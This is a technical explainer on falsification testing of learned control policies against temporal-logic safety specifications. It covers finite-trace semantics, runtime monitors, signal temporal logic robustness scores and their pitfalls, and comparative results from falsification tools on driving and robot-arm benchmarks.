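# Testing learned policies against temporal-logic safety specifications

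## Policies, runs and failure conditions in temporal logic

A learned policy is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that picks an action in each state of a system, such as how hard a car brakes or which way a robot arm turns. To test such a policy against a temporal-logic specification, a tester writes down what must never happen as a formula about states over time, then searches for runs of the policy in which it happens. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, and in 2004 Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic adapted it to the continuous signals of physical systems. Its use on neural networks is more recent and addresses a weakness in how people train them. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward functions and demonstrations guarantee nothing about the resulting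 behaviour and are poorly suited to specifying tasks that extend over time.

### A truck that must stop

Take a truck on a line of numbered cells. It must never pass cell 10. Its state is the information that fixes what can happen next, here two numbers, the position p and the speed v. At each step the truck accelerates, holds or brakes, which changes its speed by +1, 0 or −1, though never to below 0. It then moves forward by the new speed:

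v′ = max(0, v + a) and p′ = p + v′, where a is +1, 0 or −1.

The order matters. A truck that brakes at speed 3 still covers two cells in that step.

A policy assigns one of the available actions to every state. The policy under test keeps the truck's speed constant until the truck reaches cell 10 and brakes from then on. A run is the sequence of states and actions that results when a policy acts in an environment. The run from position 4 at speed 3 is as follows.

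| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Action | hold | hold | brake | brake | brake | – |

The truck enters cell 10 at full speed, brakes, and comes to rest three cells too far along. At step 3 it is in a failed state, a state in which the failure has already happened. (Whether a different policy could have avoided this failure from the same start is a separate matter, and the run alone does not settle it.)

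Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, tested neural networks on a fuller version of this problem, in which the truck also carries packages and both its accelerator and its brakes can fail. Their policies came from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to collect more reward. Nobody can read such a network's rule directly, as one can with "hold, then brake", and there are far too many states to check one at a time. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, worked with tasks of up to 80 integer variables with bounds of 70, which allows well over 10^140 combinations of values.

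### Three kinds of environment

The truck's environment is deterministic, so each action in a given state leads to exactly one successor state. A policy therefore has exactly one run from each starting state, and a tester only has to execute the policy to see what it does there. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues ran their experiments in this setting in *Debugging a Policy*.

If the brakes are unreliable, so that braking either lowers the speed by one or leaves it unchanged, the environment is non-deterministic. An action then leads to a set of possible next states, with no probabilities attached. With reliable brakes, the tested policy produced the positions 8, 9, 10, 10 from position 8 at speed 1 and stopped in time. That run is still possible, but so is 8, 9, 10, 11. Jain and colleagues count a policy as safe in a state only if none of its possible runs from there reaches a failure, so the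 second run makes this policy unsafe in the starting state. They also treat the start as a set of possible initial states, any of which may occur.

This standard is severe because the brakes could fail at every step of a run, and a moving truck would then pass cell 10 whatever its policy did. Planning researchers often restrict non-determinism by assuming fairness, which means that if a policy takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, every possible outcome of that action also occurs infinitely often. Fairness helps when a policy has to reach a goal eventually, because it rules out runs in which bad outcomes repeat forever. It does not help the truck, because it allows any finite number of brake failures in a row, and three are enough to carry the truck from cell 8 to cell 11.

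A probabilistic environment assigns a probability to each outcome. The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward for each transition. If the brakes fail one time in ten, the policy passes cell 10 from position 8 at speed 1 with probability 0.1, so the verdict is a 90% chance of meeting the requirement. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) computes such probabilities exactly for small MDPs whose runs, called episodes, all end after a fixed number of steps. The paper's policies can also be random, with a probability for each action in each state. A random policy has many runs even in a deterministic environment.

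The same system can appear in more than one of these forms. Jain and colleagues typically start with a policy trained in an MDP, with rewards for reaching goals and penalties for failing. Their tests then ignore the probabilities and look at the worst case. The tester doesn't have to estimate how often brakes fail, which may be hard to know, but a one-in-a-million outcome counts as much as an everyday one.

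### Formulas about runs

Temporal logic builds its formulas from atomic propositions, statements that are true or false in a single state, such as "position at most 10" or "the light is red". The ordinary connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" combine them. Temporal operators then relate one state of a run to later ones. Pnueli's logic concerned runs that go on forever, as an operating system ideally does, but a test run stops at some point, and testers need to know what a formula means when it does. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out the finite-run reading. For a run with steps 0 to n, and any step i along it:

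| Operator | True at step i when | Driving example | On the truck's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true at every step from i to n | The car always keeps to the speed limit | "always position ≤ 10" is false |
| eventually φ | φ is true at some step from i to n | The car eventually reaches its destination | "eventually speed = 0" is true |
| next φ | there is a step i+1, and φ is true at it | At the next step the car is in the left lane | "next position = 7" is true |
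| φ until ψ | ψ is true at some step j from i to n, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j | The car stands still until the light is green | "speed = 3 until position = 10" is true |

A formula is true of a whole run if it is true at step 0, the convention used in the last column. Many papers write "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" as G, F, X and U, or use a box, a diamond and a circle for the first three.

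φ is always true exactly when its negation is not eventually true, so the same demand on the truck can be written as a requirement or as a failure formula. The requirement is "always position ≤ 10". The failure formula is its negation, "eventually position > 10", which is true of exactly the runs that count as failures. Steinmetz and colleagues use the failure formula, while much of the literature on vehicles and other physical systems starts from the requirement.

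Rules about the next step need care at the end of a run. Consider the rule "always, if the light is red, then at the next step the car is slower". If the light turns red at the last step, there is no next step, so the rule is false under the definition in the table, even though the car has done nothing wrong. Logicians therefore distinguish a strong "next", which is false at the end of a finite run, from a weak "next", which is true there. *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for temporal logics in the proof-checking language Lean, includes both. The traffic-light rule needs the weak one. Negation turns each into the other, so someone who converts a requirement into a failure formula by hand also has to switch the type of "next".

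Some combinations of operators lose their usual meaning on finite runs. On an infinite run, "always eventually the van is at the depot" means that the van keeps coming back. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite run it means only that the van is at the depot at the last step. "Eventually always" means the same thing on a finite run. A tester who copies a formula from a textbook on infinite runs can therefore end up checking only where a vehicle was when the simulation stopped. Formulas with a condition between the two operators don't have this problem. "Always, if a pedestrian steps onto the crossing, then eventually the car stops" still constrains every step of a finite run. However, Bacchiani points out that a formula of this shape is trivially true of any run in which the condition is never met, such as one where no pedestrian appears.

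"Eventually" is also a weak requirement for a car approaching a pedestrian, because stopping an hour later would satisfy it. Time-bounded operators fix this by adding a time interval. "Eventually within [0, 3] speed = 0" is true if the vehicle is at rest at some moment within the next three time units, and "always within [5, 10] φ" is true if φ holds at every moment from five to ten units from now. Signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic introduced, combines such intervals with propositions about real-valued quantities, of the form "some function of the state is at least some threshold". The truck's condition fits that form as 10 − p ≥ 0. With such quantities, a run can have a robustness score as well as a true-or-false verdict. The score measures how far the run satisfies or violates a requirement.

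With one step as the unit of time, the truck's run satisfies "eventually within [0, 5] speed = 0" but violates the same formula with an upper bound of 4. It also satisfies "always within [0, 2] position ≤ 10". A simulation that stopped after step 2 would have shown no failure, even though the truck was exactly at the position limit and still moving at speed 3.

### Safety and liveness

The kind of property determines whether a longer simulation could change the verdict. A safety property prohibits something bad, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985) give precise definitions of both in *Defining Liveness*. They consider infinite runs, and treat a run that ends as one that repeats its last state forever.

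A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates it. For example, if the truck's first positions are 4, 7, 10 and 12, the run violates "always position ≤ 10" whatever the truck does next. The tester can therefore stop the simulation at 12 and report the violation.

A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. A truck that starts at position 4 with speed 0 stays in cell 4, because the tested policy holds its speed. It meets the safety requirement but never delivers anything. Yet no finite stretch of 4, 4, 4, 4 refutes "eventually position = 10", because the positions alone don't rule out the truck accelerating at the next step. A tester can still conclude that the truck will never move if they also know that the environment is deterministic and the policy depends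 only on the current state, because a state that has repeated will then repeat forever. These facts can't be read from the observed positions, and they would not hold for a network that reacts to noisy camera images.

Many everyday requirements combine safety and liveness. "The car stands still until the light is green" has a safety part, that the car does not move before green, and a liveness part, that green eventually comes. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property splits into a safety property and a liveness property, both of which a run must satisfy. Their proof takes the smallest safety property that contains the original property, and the liveness part excludes only the runs that this safety property admits but the original does not. If the light is broken and stays red, a car that keeps waiting violates the liveness part of the "until" formula, even though it cannot control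 the light. The tester probably wanted the weak version of "until", which is also true if the light never changes and the car never moves.

Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Eventually the car stops" is a liveness property, but "the car stops within three seconds" is a safety property, since a three-second recording in which the car keeps moving permanently refutes it. The same thing happens whenever a tester evaluates "eventually" on a finite run. De Giacomo and Vardi rightly remark that "liveness" is not quite the right word there. The formula is false if the good event has not occurred by the last step, so the test checks a deadline equal to the length of the simulation. A policy can therefore fail only because the simulation was too short. This is one practical reason why work on testing policies leans towards requirements of the form "always not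 bad", where a longer simulation cannot undo a violation.

### Testing and verification

Verification tries to prove that a policy meets its requirement on every possible run. Its classic method is model checking, which, as Manganaris and colleagues describe it, explores all executions of a discrete model of the system and either confirms the requirement or returns a run that violates it. Testing, as Steinmetz and colleagues describe it, only tries to find cases of undesirable behaviour. When the tester searches through environment behaviours or starting states for such a case, the search is called falsification.

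The truck example is small enough for both. Suppose that the truck starts at a position from 0 to 10 with a speed from 0 to 3, which gives 44 starting states. The condition "position at most 10 and speed at most 1" is true in 22 of them. Below cell 10 the policy holds, so the truck advances by at most one cell and the condition is still true. In cell 10 the policy brakes, the speed drops to 0, and the truck stays put. The condition therefore stays true once it is true, and no run of any length from these 22 states passes cell 10. This fully verifies half of the starting states. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of safety properties are based on invariance arguments of this type.

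All 22 of the faster starts fail, because at speed 2 or 3 the truck either jumps over cell 10 or lands on it too fast to stop there. A tester who picks a start at random has an even chance of finding a failure on the first run, and the single run from position 4 at speed 3 proves that the policy does not meet the requirement from every start. A tester who tried only slow starts would find no failures, even after running all 22.

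For learned policies on larger tasks, the complete analysis is often infeasible, and memory runs out before time does. Jain and colleagues tried value iteration, a standard algorithm that in their implementation first builds the state space, and it almost always exceeded a 12-gigabyte memory limit during that step. Schmalz and Jain ran out of memory just listing the failed states of their benchmark tasks. Manganaris and colleagues survey many verification methods that avoid listing states one by one, but each works only under its own assumptions about the policy and the environment, and a proof about a model applies to the real vehicle only as far as the model is accurate. A tester needs only a way to execute the policy and a way to evaluate the formula on the resulting run.

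## How a formula becomes a verdict and a score

The truck's limit is easy to check because each position either exceeds 10 or does not. But many safety rules connect events at different moments, so a single state does not show whether the truck has broken them. To check these rules, a monitor (a program that evaluates a formula as a run unfolds) has to carry some information from one step to the next.

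### What the rest of the run must still satisfy

Suppose the truck has a warning light and must brake within the next two steps whenever the light is on. As a formula, this is "always, if warning, then eventually within [1, 2] braking". The truck's state now also records whether the light is on and whether the truck braked in the step that led to that state.

Bacchiani evaluates formulas by progression, which means that after each step the monitor rewrites the formula to contain only what the rest of the run must satisfy. Until the warning light comes on, that is the original rule. If the light comes on at step 4, the monitor adds "brake at step 5 or step 6". If the truck doesn't brake at step 5, the addition shrinks to "brake at step 6". If the truck then brakes at step 6, the monitor removes the addition. If it doesn't, the whole formula becomes "false" and stays false however the run continues.

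However long the run is, only four different remainders can occur here. They can serve as the states of a finite automaton, a machine that reads a run one step at a time and moves between a fixed number of states:

| Monitor state | Brakes, light off | Brakes, light on | No braking, light off | No braking, light on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | clear | two steps left | clear | two steps left |
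| Two steps left | clear | two steps left | one step left | one step left |
| One step left | clear | two steps left | failed | failed |
| Failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

A second warning during the countdown needs no extra state, because braking by the earlier deadline also meets the later one. If the simulation stops with one step left, the truck has not yet broken the rule, since it could still have braked at the next step.

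Automata can also represent rules about runs that never end. Manganaris and colleagues give a three-state automaton for a robot that must keep returning to two offices. The automaton accepts a run that returns it to a particular state infinitely often, which no finite test can show.

### Adding the monitor to the state

Two trucks are both at position 6 with speed 2, and their brakes and warning lights are off. The first truck's light was on a step ago, while the second has never had a warning. If neither brakes next, only the first breaks the rule. Position, speed, light and brakes are therefore not enough to define a failed state.

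The solution is to pair each state of the environment with the monitor's current state, which gives the product of environment and monitor. In the product, one truck is at "position 6, speed 2, one step left" and the other is at "position 6, speed 2, clear". The warning rule becomes "never enter a state where the monitor's state is failed", which has the same form as "never pass cell 10".

This works for every safety formula because no continuation can undo a violation, so the monitor can move to "failed" when one occurs and stay there. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, make violations permanent in training rewards too. Their monitor gives a fixed penalty at every step after a safety violation, so that a self-driving car that has run a red light can't recover a positive return later.

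The drawback is a larger state space. The warning monitor can multiply the number of states by four, and five independent rules of the same size could multiply it by 4^5 = 1,024.

A policy may also need the product state to follow the rule. A deterministic policy that sees only position, speed, light and brakes must choose the same action for both trucks, so it either brakes unnecessarily in one case or breaks the rule in the other. Adalat and Belardinelli prove that a policy can pursue the monitor's goal optimally using only the current product state. A tester who finds a violation of such a rule should therefore check whether the network had access to the warning history.

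The verdict can be wrong if the monitor reads the state at the wrong time. Suppose "braking" means that the truck actually slowed down, and the brakes sometimes fail. The monitor then has to read the state the truck reached after the action. Bacchiani makes this a general condition for random environments, where the current state doesn't determine the next one.

The other problem arises when a monitor reads samples of a continuous signal. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition between falsification tools in which a separate program rechecks the reported violations. That program could not confirm some results from FalCAuN, a tool that reduces signals to samples before it checks the formula. A check that uses only samples finds "eventually φ" false if φ is true only between two samples, and it misses a violation of "always φ"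 that is brief enough to fall between them.

### Robustness in signal temporal logic

A yes-or-no verdict treats a truck that rolls one cell too far like one that rolls fifty cells too far. Robustness adds the distance. Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas published a score of this kind in 2009, and Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler followed with one for signal temporal logic in 2010. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, set out the usual definition, which builds the score of a formula from the scores of its parts. Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t:

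| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(state) ≥ 0 | the value of f at time t |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always within [a, b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| eventually within [a, b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ until within [a, b] ψ | for each t′ from t + a to t + b, take the smallest of ρ(ψ, t′) and all ρ(φ, t″) with t ≤ t″ < t′; the score is the largest of these results |

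An "and" is false as soon as one part is false, so its score is the minimum of its parts' scores. "Always" is an "and" over time, so it also takes the minimum. "Or" and "eventually" need only one success, so they take the maximum. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this version of the score as the most common in testing and monitoring.

For the truck's requirement "always position ≤ 10", the function f is 10 − p. The table compares three runs from position 4 at speed 3:

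| Actions | Positions | 10 − p | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested policy | 4, 7, 10, 12, 13, 13 | 6, 3, 0, −2, −3, −3 | −3 |
| Brake, hold, brake, brake | 4, 6, 8, 9, 9 | 6, 4, 2, 1, 1 | +1 |
| Hold, brake, brake, brake | 4, 7, 9, 10, 10 | 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

A positive score guarantees that the run satisfies the requirement, and a negative score guarantees that it does not. A score of 0 is inconclusive. The run that stops in cell 10 scores 0 under both "position ≤ 10", which it satisfies, and "position < 10", which it violates. A condition such as "speed = 0", if written as −v ≥ 0, can never score above 0, so even a truck at rest gets an inconclusive score. With "speed ≤ 0.5", a truck at rest scores +0.5.

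The monitor can compute an "always" score by storing only the smallest margin so far, not the whole run. Adalat and Belardinelli's quantitative monitors keep running minima and maxima in registers, although they use values from 0 to 1 instead of signed distances.

All of these scores measure distance in space. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) distinguishes them from temporal robustness, which measures how well a run tolerates delays and early events. A truck that stops in cell 9 just before a deadline has a spatial margin of one full cell but hardly any time to spare.

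### Where the score misleads

Testers use robustness to search for failures by changing the inputs in whichever direction lowers the score. This only works if the score changes with the inputs. When the tested policy starts at speed 1, it stops in cell 10 from each of the eleven starting positions from 0 to 10, and every run scores exactly 0. If a search varied only the position, these scores would not show which way to change it, or that every start at speed 2 or 3 fails.

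The score can also jump. At speed 3, starting positions 7, 8 and 9 give −3, −4 and −5, and position 10 gives −3 again. Khandait and colleagues mention Part-X, a search method that divides the input space into regions partly because robustness can be discontinuous. *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023) adds that the minimum can be very pessimistic, since only the most critical points of a run determine the score. It also says that minima and maxima make the score non-smooth, which hinders gradient-based and heuristic optimisation.

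One remedy is to average, so that more moments of the run affect the score. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) replaces the minimum and maximum with arithmetic and geometric means, and the 2023 paper adapts this score to its own logic. Both prove that the new score is sound, so a search can still use its sign to tell whether a run satisfies the formula.

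Averaging has its own drawback, because a run can score better just by failing later. Suppose the score is the mean of the violations over a run, with steps without a violation counted as zero. The tested policy's run in the truck example then scores −(2 + 3 + 3)/6, or about −1.3. A run with positions 1, 2, 4, 7, 10, 13 scores −0.5, although its minimum is also −3 and the truck is still moving at speed 3 when the simulation ends.

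Mixed units cause a different failure. Zhang and colleagues consider the rule that a car's speed must be above 20 km/h whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). At each moment, the rule's score is the larger of 4000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3,000 rpm and 15 km/h, these values are 1,000 and −5, so the score is 1,000. Slowing the car to 5 km/h brings it closer to a violation, but the score stays the same. If the tester measures engine speed in revolutions per hour instead, the score rises to 60,000 without any change in the car.

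They tested how much this matters with a simulated automatic transmission and the requirement that speed stay below a threshold and the engine below 4,780 rpm. They multiplied the speed signal and its threshold by the same factor, so that exactly the same driving inputs violated every version. Then they ran Breach, an established falsification tool that uses ordinary robustness, 30 times on each of five thresholds. The table shows the average number of successful searches out of 30, next to their own method:

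| Factor applied to speed | Breach | Bandit method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

Multiplying the speed signal by 10 brings speed and engine revolutions to a similar size, as a careful tester might do to solve the problem, but it nearly eliminates the successes. Suppose the threshold is 135 km/h and the car is doing 100 km/h at 4,500 rpm. In the original units, the margins are 35 for speed and 280 for the engine, so the minimum is the speed margin. After the multiplication, they are 350 and 280, so the minimum is the engine margin. The search then pushes the engine toward 4,780 rpm, which this model never reaches. Shrinking the speed signal helped only because speed was the part that could fail, and a tester usually doesn't know that in advance.

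Zhang and colleagues therefore stop comparing the two margins. Their method chooses which part of the formula to attack in each round by treating the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The reward for a part is the fraction by which earlier rounds have lowered its score. A fall from 35 to 14 counts as 0.6, and so does a fall from 350 to 140, so the units cancel. For an "or", where a violation needs both parts to be false at once, the method scores one part only at the moments when the other is already false. The method also beat Breach on average in all eleven groups of requirements that had not been rescaled, but it handles only formulas with two parts.

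ForeSee, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, handles larger formulas. According to Khandait and colleagues, it computes a number for one selected part of the formula and true or false for the others, and learns which selection works best. Its advantage depends on how rare failures are. On a combined requirement about vehicle speed and engine speed, ForeSee and random testing both found a violation in all ten trials, but ForeSee needed 163 simulations on average and random testing needed 59.

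Another entrant, CRLFal, rewards its search at each step according to how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. It found a violation of the requirement "speed below 120 for the first 20 seconds" in all ten trials, using 31 simulations on average, while random testing and ARIsTEO never found one. But CRLFal also uses reinforcement learning to generate its inputs and accepts only a restricted form of input signal, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

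### Connecting predicates to a simulator

All of this assumes that the monitor has a value for every proposition. For "position ≤ 10", it only has to look up one number. For "the gripper touches the cup", someone has to decide which simulator objects count as the gripper and the cup, find where the simulator stores contacts between them, and decide how much force counts as touching.

Many tools leave these decisions to hand-written code, and *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) lists several. SafeManip checks temporal-logic rules with predicates that its developers wrote into a modified copy of the simulator, and LabGuard looks up names in a hand-maintained registry. Such tools need their objects and predicates defined in advance, so they have no predicate for a contact that nobody anticipated.

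Their own tool, SPECOLA, reads the available signals from the simulator. An adapter, a small program for each simulator, translates the simulator's state into a list of entities with named numerical properties. The list also includes contacts between the robot and other bodies, which appear as they occur during a run. The tester writes formulas over these names. In a task where a robot puts a bowl into a drawer, a one-line formula requires every contact force on the robot to stay below 140 newtons, and SPECOLA turns it into a separate monitor for each contact. The tool checks the names in the formulas against the scene before the run, then evaluates the formulas after every action.

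In 36 tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks for robot arms, this monitoring lengthened each control cycle by 17.6% on average and left the robot's actions byte-identical. Most of the extra time went into reading the simulator's state, which took 3.3 milliseconds per step, while evaluating the formulas took 0.5 milliseconds. SPECOLA needs to know that state exactly, which a physical robot with noisy and delayed sensors cannot do.

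Even when signals are read automatically, someone still has to choose the thresholds. Mensah and Kress-Gazit copied the success conditions of existing benchmarks into SPECOLA and examined the scores. In one task, a robot had to put two mugs on two plates, and the benchmark required each mug's centre to be less than 30 millimetres from the plate's centre. A policy called π0.5 failed 5 of 50 runs. All five missed the condition by less than 4 millimetres, with both mugs standing on their plates. If these runs count as successes, its rate rises from 90% to 100%, the same as that of the policy it was compared with, so the difference the benchmark reported came entirely from a hand-picked threshold.

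The opposite error also occurred. The same mug task ends as soon as the success condition is true, even for an instant. Mensah and Kress-Gazit let another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, continue for one more second after each of its 47 successes and checked the formula "the goal has held throughout the past second". It was true in only 16. In one run the mug had touched the plate while the gripper still held it, and the robot then lifted it back up by 26.5 millimetres. The "on the plate" predicate was accurate at the moment of contact, but the benchmark lacked the temporal operator needed to match the meaning of the task description.

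Scoring each predicate separately helps to find such problems and avoids taking a minimum over values in different units. In a task with three bowls, the goal combined angles in degrees with distances in centimetres. The benchmark gave all six of π0.5's failures the same partial score. The individual monitors showed that in one run the robot had stacked the bowls correctly but not returned its arms, while in another it had returned its arms but the bowls had tipped over.

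Even a threshold from an official document may not suit a particular task. The 140-newton limit follows a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. When Mensah and Kress-Gazit applied it to a task in which a robot switches on a stove, 42 of OpenVLA-OFT's 49 successful runs violated it, each time because a finger was pressing the stove button. They then wrote a more detailed rule, under which the force must stay below 280 newtons and any force above 140 must drop back below 140 within half a second. Violations fell to 15, of which 14 were sustained presses and one was a brief spike above 280 newtons.

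## How testers search for failing runs

Falsification is a loop. The tester chooses a starting state and a behaviour for the environment, runs the policy, scores the run, and uses the score to choose again. The loop ends at the first violation or when the simulation budget runs out.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through the loop on a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The car starts at rest, and its speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The environment is the driver, who controls throttle and brake for 50 seconds. To get a finite search problem, the paper describes the throttle by seven evenly spaced values and the brake by three, and interpolates between them, so each test is a list of ten numbers.

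In one test, the throttle is fully open at the first three points and closed at the rest, with no braking. The speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the robustness is about +0.4. The third point is at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25, so the throttle begins to close slightly too early to cause a violation. With the throttle open throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 and the robustness is about −0.2, which is a violation.

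### Random testing

Random testing draws each test independently, without using the scores. It needs only a simulator, a range for each input and a yes-or-no verdict on each run. If a fraction f of all inputs causes a failure, finding the first failure takes 1/f tests on average.

That fraction varies enormously in the yearly ARCH falsification competition, whose 2026 results Khandait and colleagues published in July. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. Part-X also estimated, with 95% confidence, how much of the input space leads to a violation. One rule says that the transmission must stay in third gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Part-X put the failing share at 84% to 100%, and random testing needed 1.5 simulations on average. For the speed limit of 120 the estimate was 0 to 0.06%, and random testing found nothing in any trial.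 (These estimates are not watertight. For the same rule about second gear, Part-X found violations in all ten trials and still reported an upper bound of zero.)

A policy worth testing usually fails only rarely, so random testing is mainly useful as a baseline. Some elaborate tools still don't beat it.

### Following the robustness score

A search that uses the robustness score can start from a near miss and find a failure. Evolutionary search runs a batch of inputs, keeps those with the lowest robustness and draws the next batch from around them. ForeSee uses this type of search on whichever part of the formula it has selected. However, the batches can gather around an input that has the lowest robustness in its neighbourhood but still meets the requirement.

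Bayesian optimisation is designed for simulations that take a long time to run. It fits a statistical model to the runs so far and uses it to predict the robustness of untested inputs, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tests an input where the predicted robustness is low or the uncertainty is high. The version in Ψ-TaLiRo, another competition entrant, starts with 100 samples and then chooses one test at a time. Such models usually assume that similar inputs have similar robustness, which is wrong wherever the robustness jumps.

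If a single simulation takes hours, even this may be too slow. ARIsTEO builds a fast approximation of the simulator from a few runs, searches the approximation for a violation, and replays the violating input on the original simulator. If the violation doesn't occur there, ARIsTEO uses the new run to improve the approximation and searches again.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead let a language model choose the next test. Their prompt contains the formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the ten latest tests, with their scores and the moment in each run that determined the score. On 6 of 21 requirements, the model found a violation with its first simulation in every trial, before it had any scores to use. It can read "throttle" and "speed ≤ 120" and propose full throttle, whereas a numerical optimiser receives only ten unlabelled numbers. But on a neural-network controller that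 positions a magnet, the language model succeeded in only one trial of ten, while random testing succeeded in all ten, with 39 simulations on average. The language model was limited to 100 simulations per trial, but that would have been enough for a typical random search.

A similar tool, GLLMPro, entered the 2026 competition. The table gives the average number of simulations in successful trials, with the number of successful trials out of ten in brackets. All inputs here stay constant between fixed points in time.

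| Requirement | Random | Ψ-TaLiRo (Bayesian) | ForeSee (evolutionary) | CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | GLLMPro (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 seconds | – (0) | 1,132 (5) | 473 (8) | 31 (10) | 1 (10) |
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 19 (10) | 14 (10) | 52 (7) | 21 (10) | 1 (10) |
| Fourth gear lasts at least 2.5 seconds | 48 (10) | 37 (10) | 40 (10) | 23 (10) | 161 (10) |
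| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 | 472 (10) | 782 (6) | 252 (10) | 53 (10) | 317 (9) |

No tool beat GLLMPro when full throttle was enough to violate the requirement. For the fourth-gear rule, where no extreme input is the obvious choice, GLLMPro needed more than three times as many simulations as random testing. CRLFal did well on all four requirements. Still, Khandait and colleagues did not name a winner, because no tool had a definitive advantage over all the others across the competition. Some tools did not support every requirement, and some needed tuning for each experiment. Ψ-TaLiRo also had to share one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the requirements on the same model, which makes its results look worse.

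Human knowledge of the system can't reliably replace a good search. ATheNA lets engineers add their own scoring function, and its team reverse-engineered each model to write one. For the speed limit, the function rewarded high throttle and low braking, but ATheNA found no violation in ten trials.

The choice of tool can also determine whether testers find any failures in a system. In 2026, no entrant found a violation of the pressure requirement on a steam condenser controlled by a neural network. In the 2025 results that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use for comparison, FReaK, a tool that did not take part in 2026, found a violation in each of its ten trials, using 45 simulations on average.

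### Constraining the environment

A search will use any behaviour that the tester allows the environment. *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. If the car ahead may drive backwards on a motorway, no controller can be safe, so a collision is trivial to find and the tester learns nothing about the controller from it.

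They therefore write two formulas, a constraint on the environment and a requirement on the system under test. A run counts as a failure only if it satisfies the first and violates the second, so the failure formula is "constraint and not requirement". They applied this to three driving scenarios:

| Scenario | Constraint on the other car | Requirement on the tested car |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | always minimum speed ≤ its speed ≤ speed limit | always distance ≥ safe distance |
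| Another car merges | it starts more than the safe distance ahead | always distance ≥ safe distance |
| Yellow light | always speed < limit, and never crosses the line on red | never crosses the line on red |

In the first scenario, the minimum speed is slightly above zero, which rules out reversing. In the second, without the constraint, the merging car could always drive into the side of the tested car.

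Constraints can be too tight as well as too loose. Real drivers occasionally reverse on a motorway, and a search under the first constraint will never show how the controller reacts when they do. The exact boundary can matter too. In the 2026 competition, the validation program rejected some of ARIsTEO's tests because a throttle angle was exactly 61.2 degrees, and the rules required it to be smaller. The original values were just below the limit, but the export to a file had rounded them up.

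A constraint that excludes absurd behaviour still doesn't prove that a better controller could have avoided a particular crash, which is a separate question.

### Reinforcement learning as the adversary

The ten numbers in the throttle example fix the whole test in advance. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning instead reacts during the run. In the car-following scenario of Qin and colleagues, the adversary controls the lead car. At each step it observes the distance between the cars and both speeds, then chooses one of three accelerations.

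The difficulty is stopping the adversary from breaking its own constraints to cause a crash. Qin and colleagues rank the constraints by priority and give a reward only at the end of the run. If the adversary has met every constraint, its reward is the robustness of the negated requirement, which is positive when the tested car has failed. Otherwise, the highest-ranked broken constraint and every constraint below it each contribute the lowest possible score. Suppose scores range from −10 to 10 and there are three constraints. The adversary's reward is −30 if it breaks the top constraint and −10 if it breaks only the bottom one, even if it causes a crash. If it causes a crash without breaking any constraint, its reward is up to 10.

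With this reward, the adversary reached a success rate of about 55% in the car-following scenario. In the merging scenario, it caused a collision in 71% of its training runs after 106 runs and two and a half hours, and in 76% after 371 runs and more than nine hours. The tested cars used hand-written controllers, but the method is the same for a neural network.

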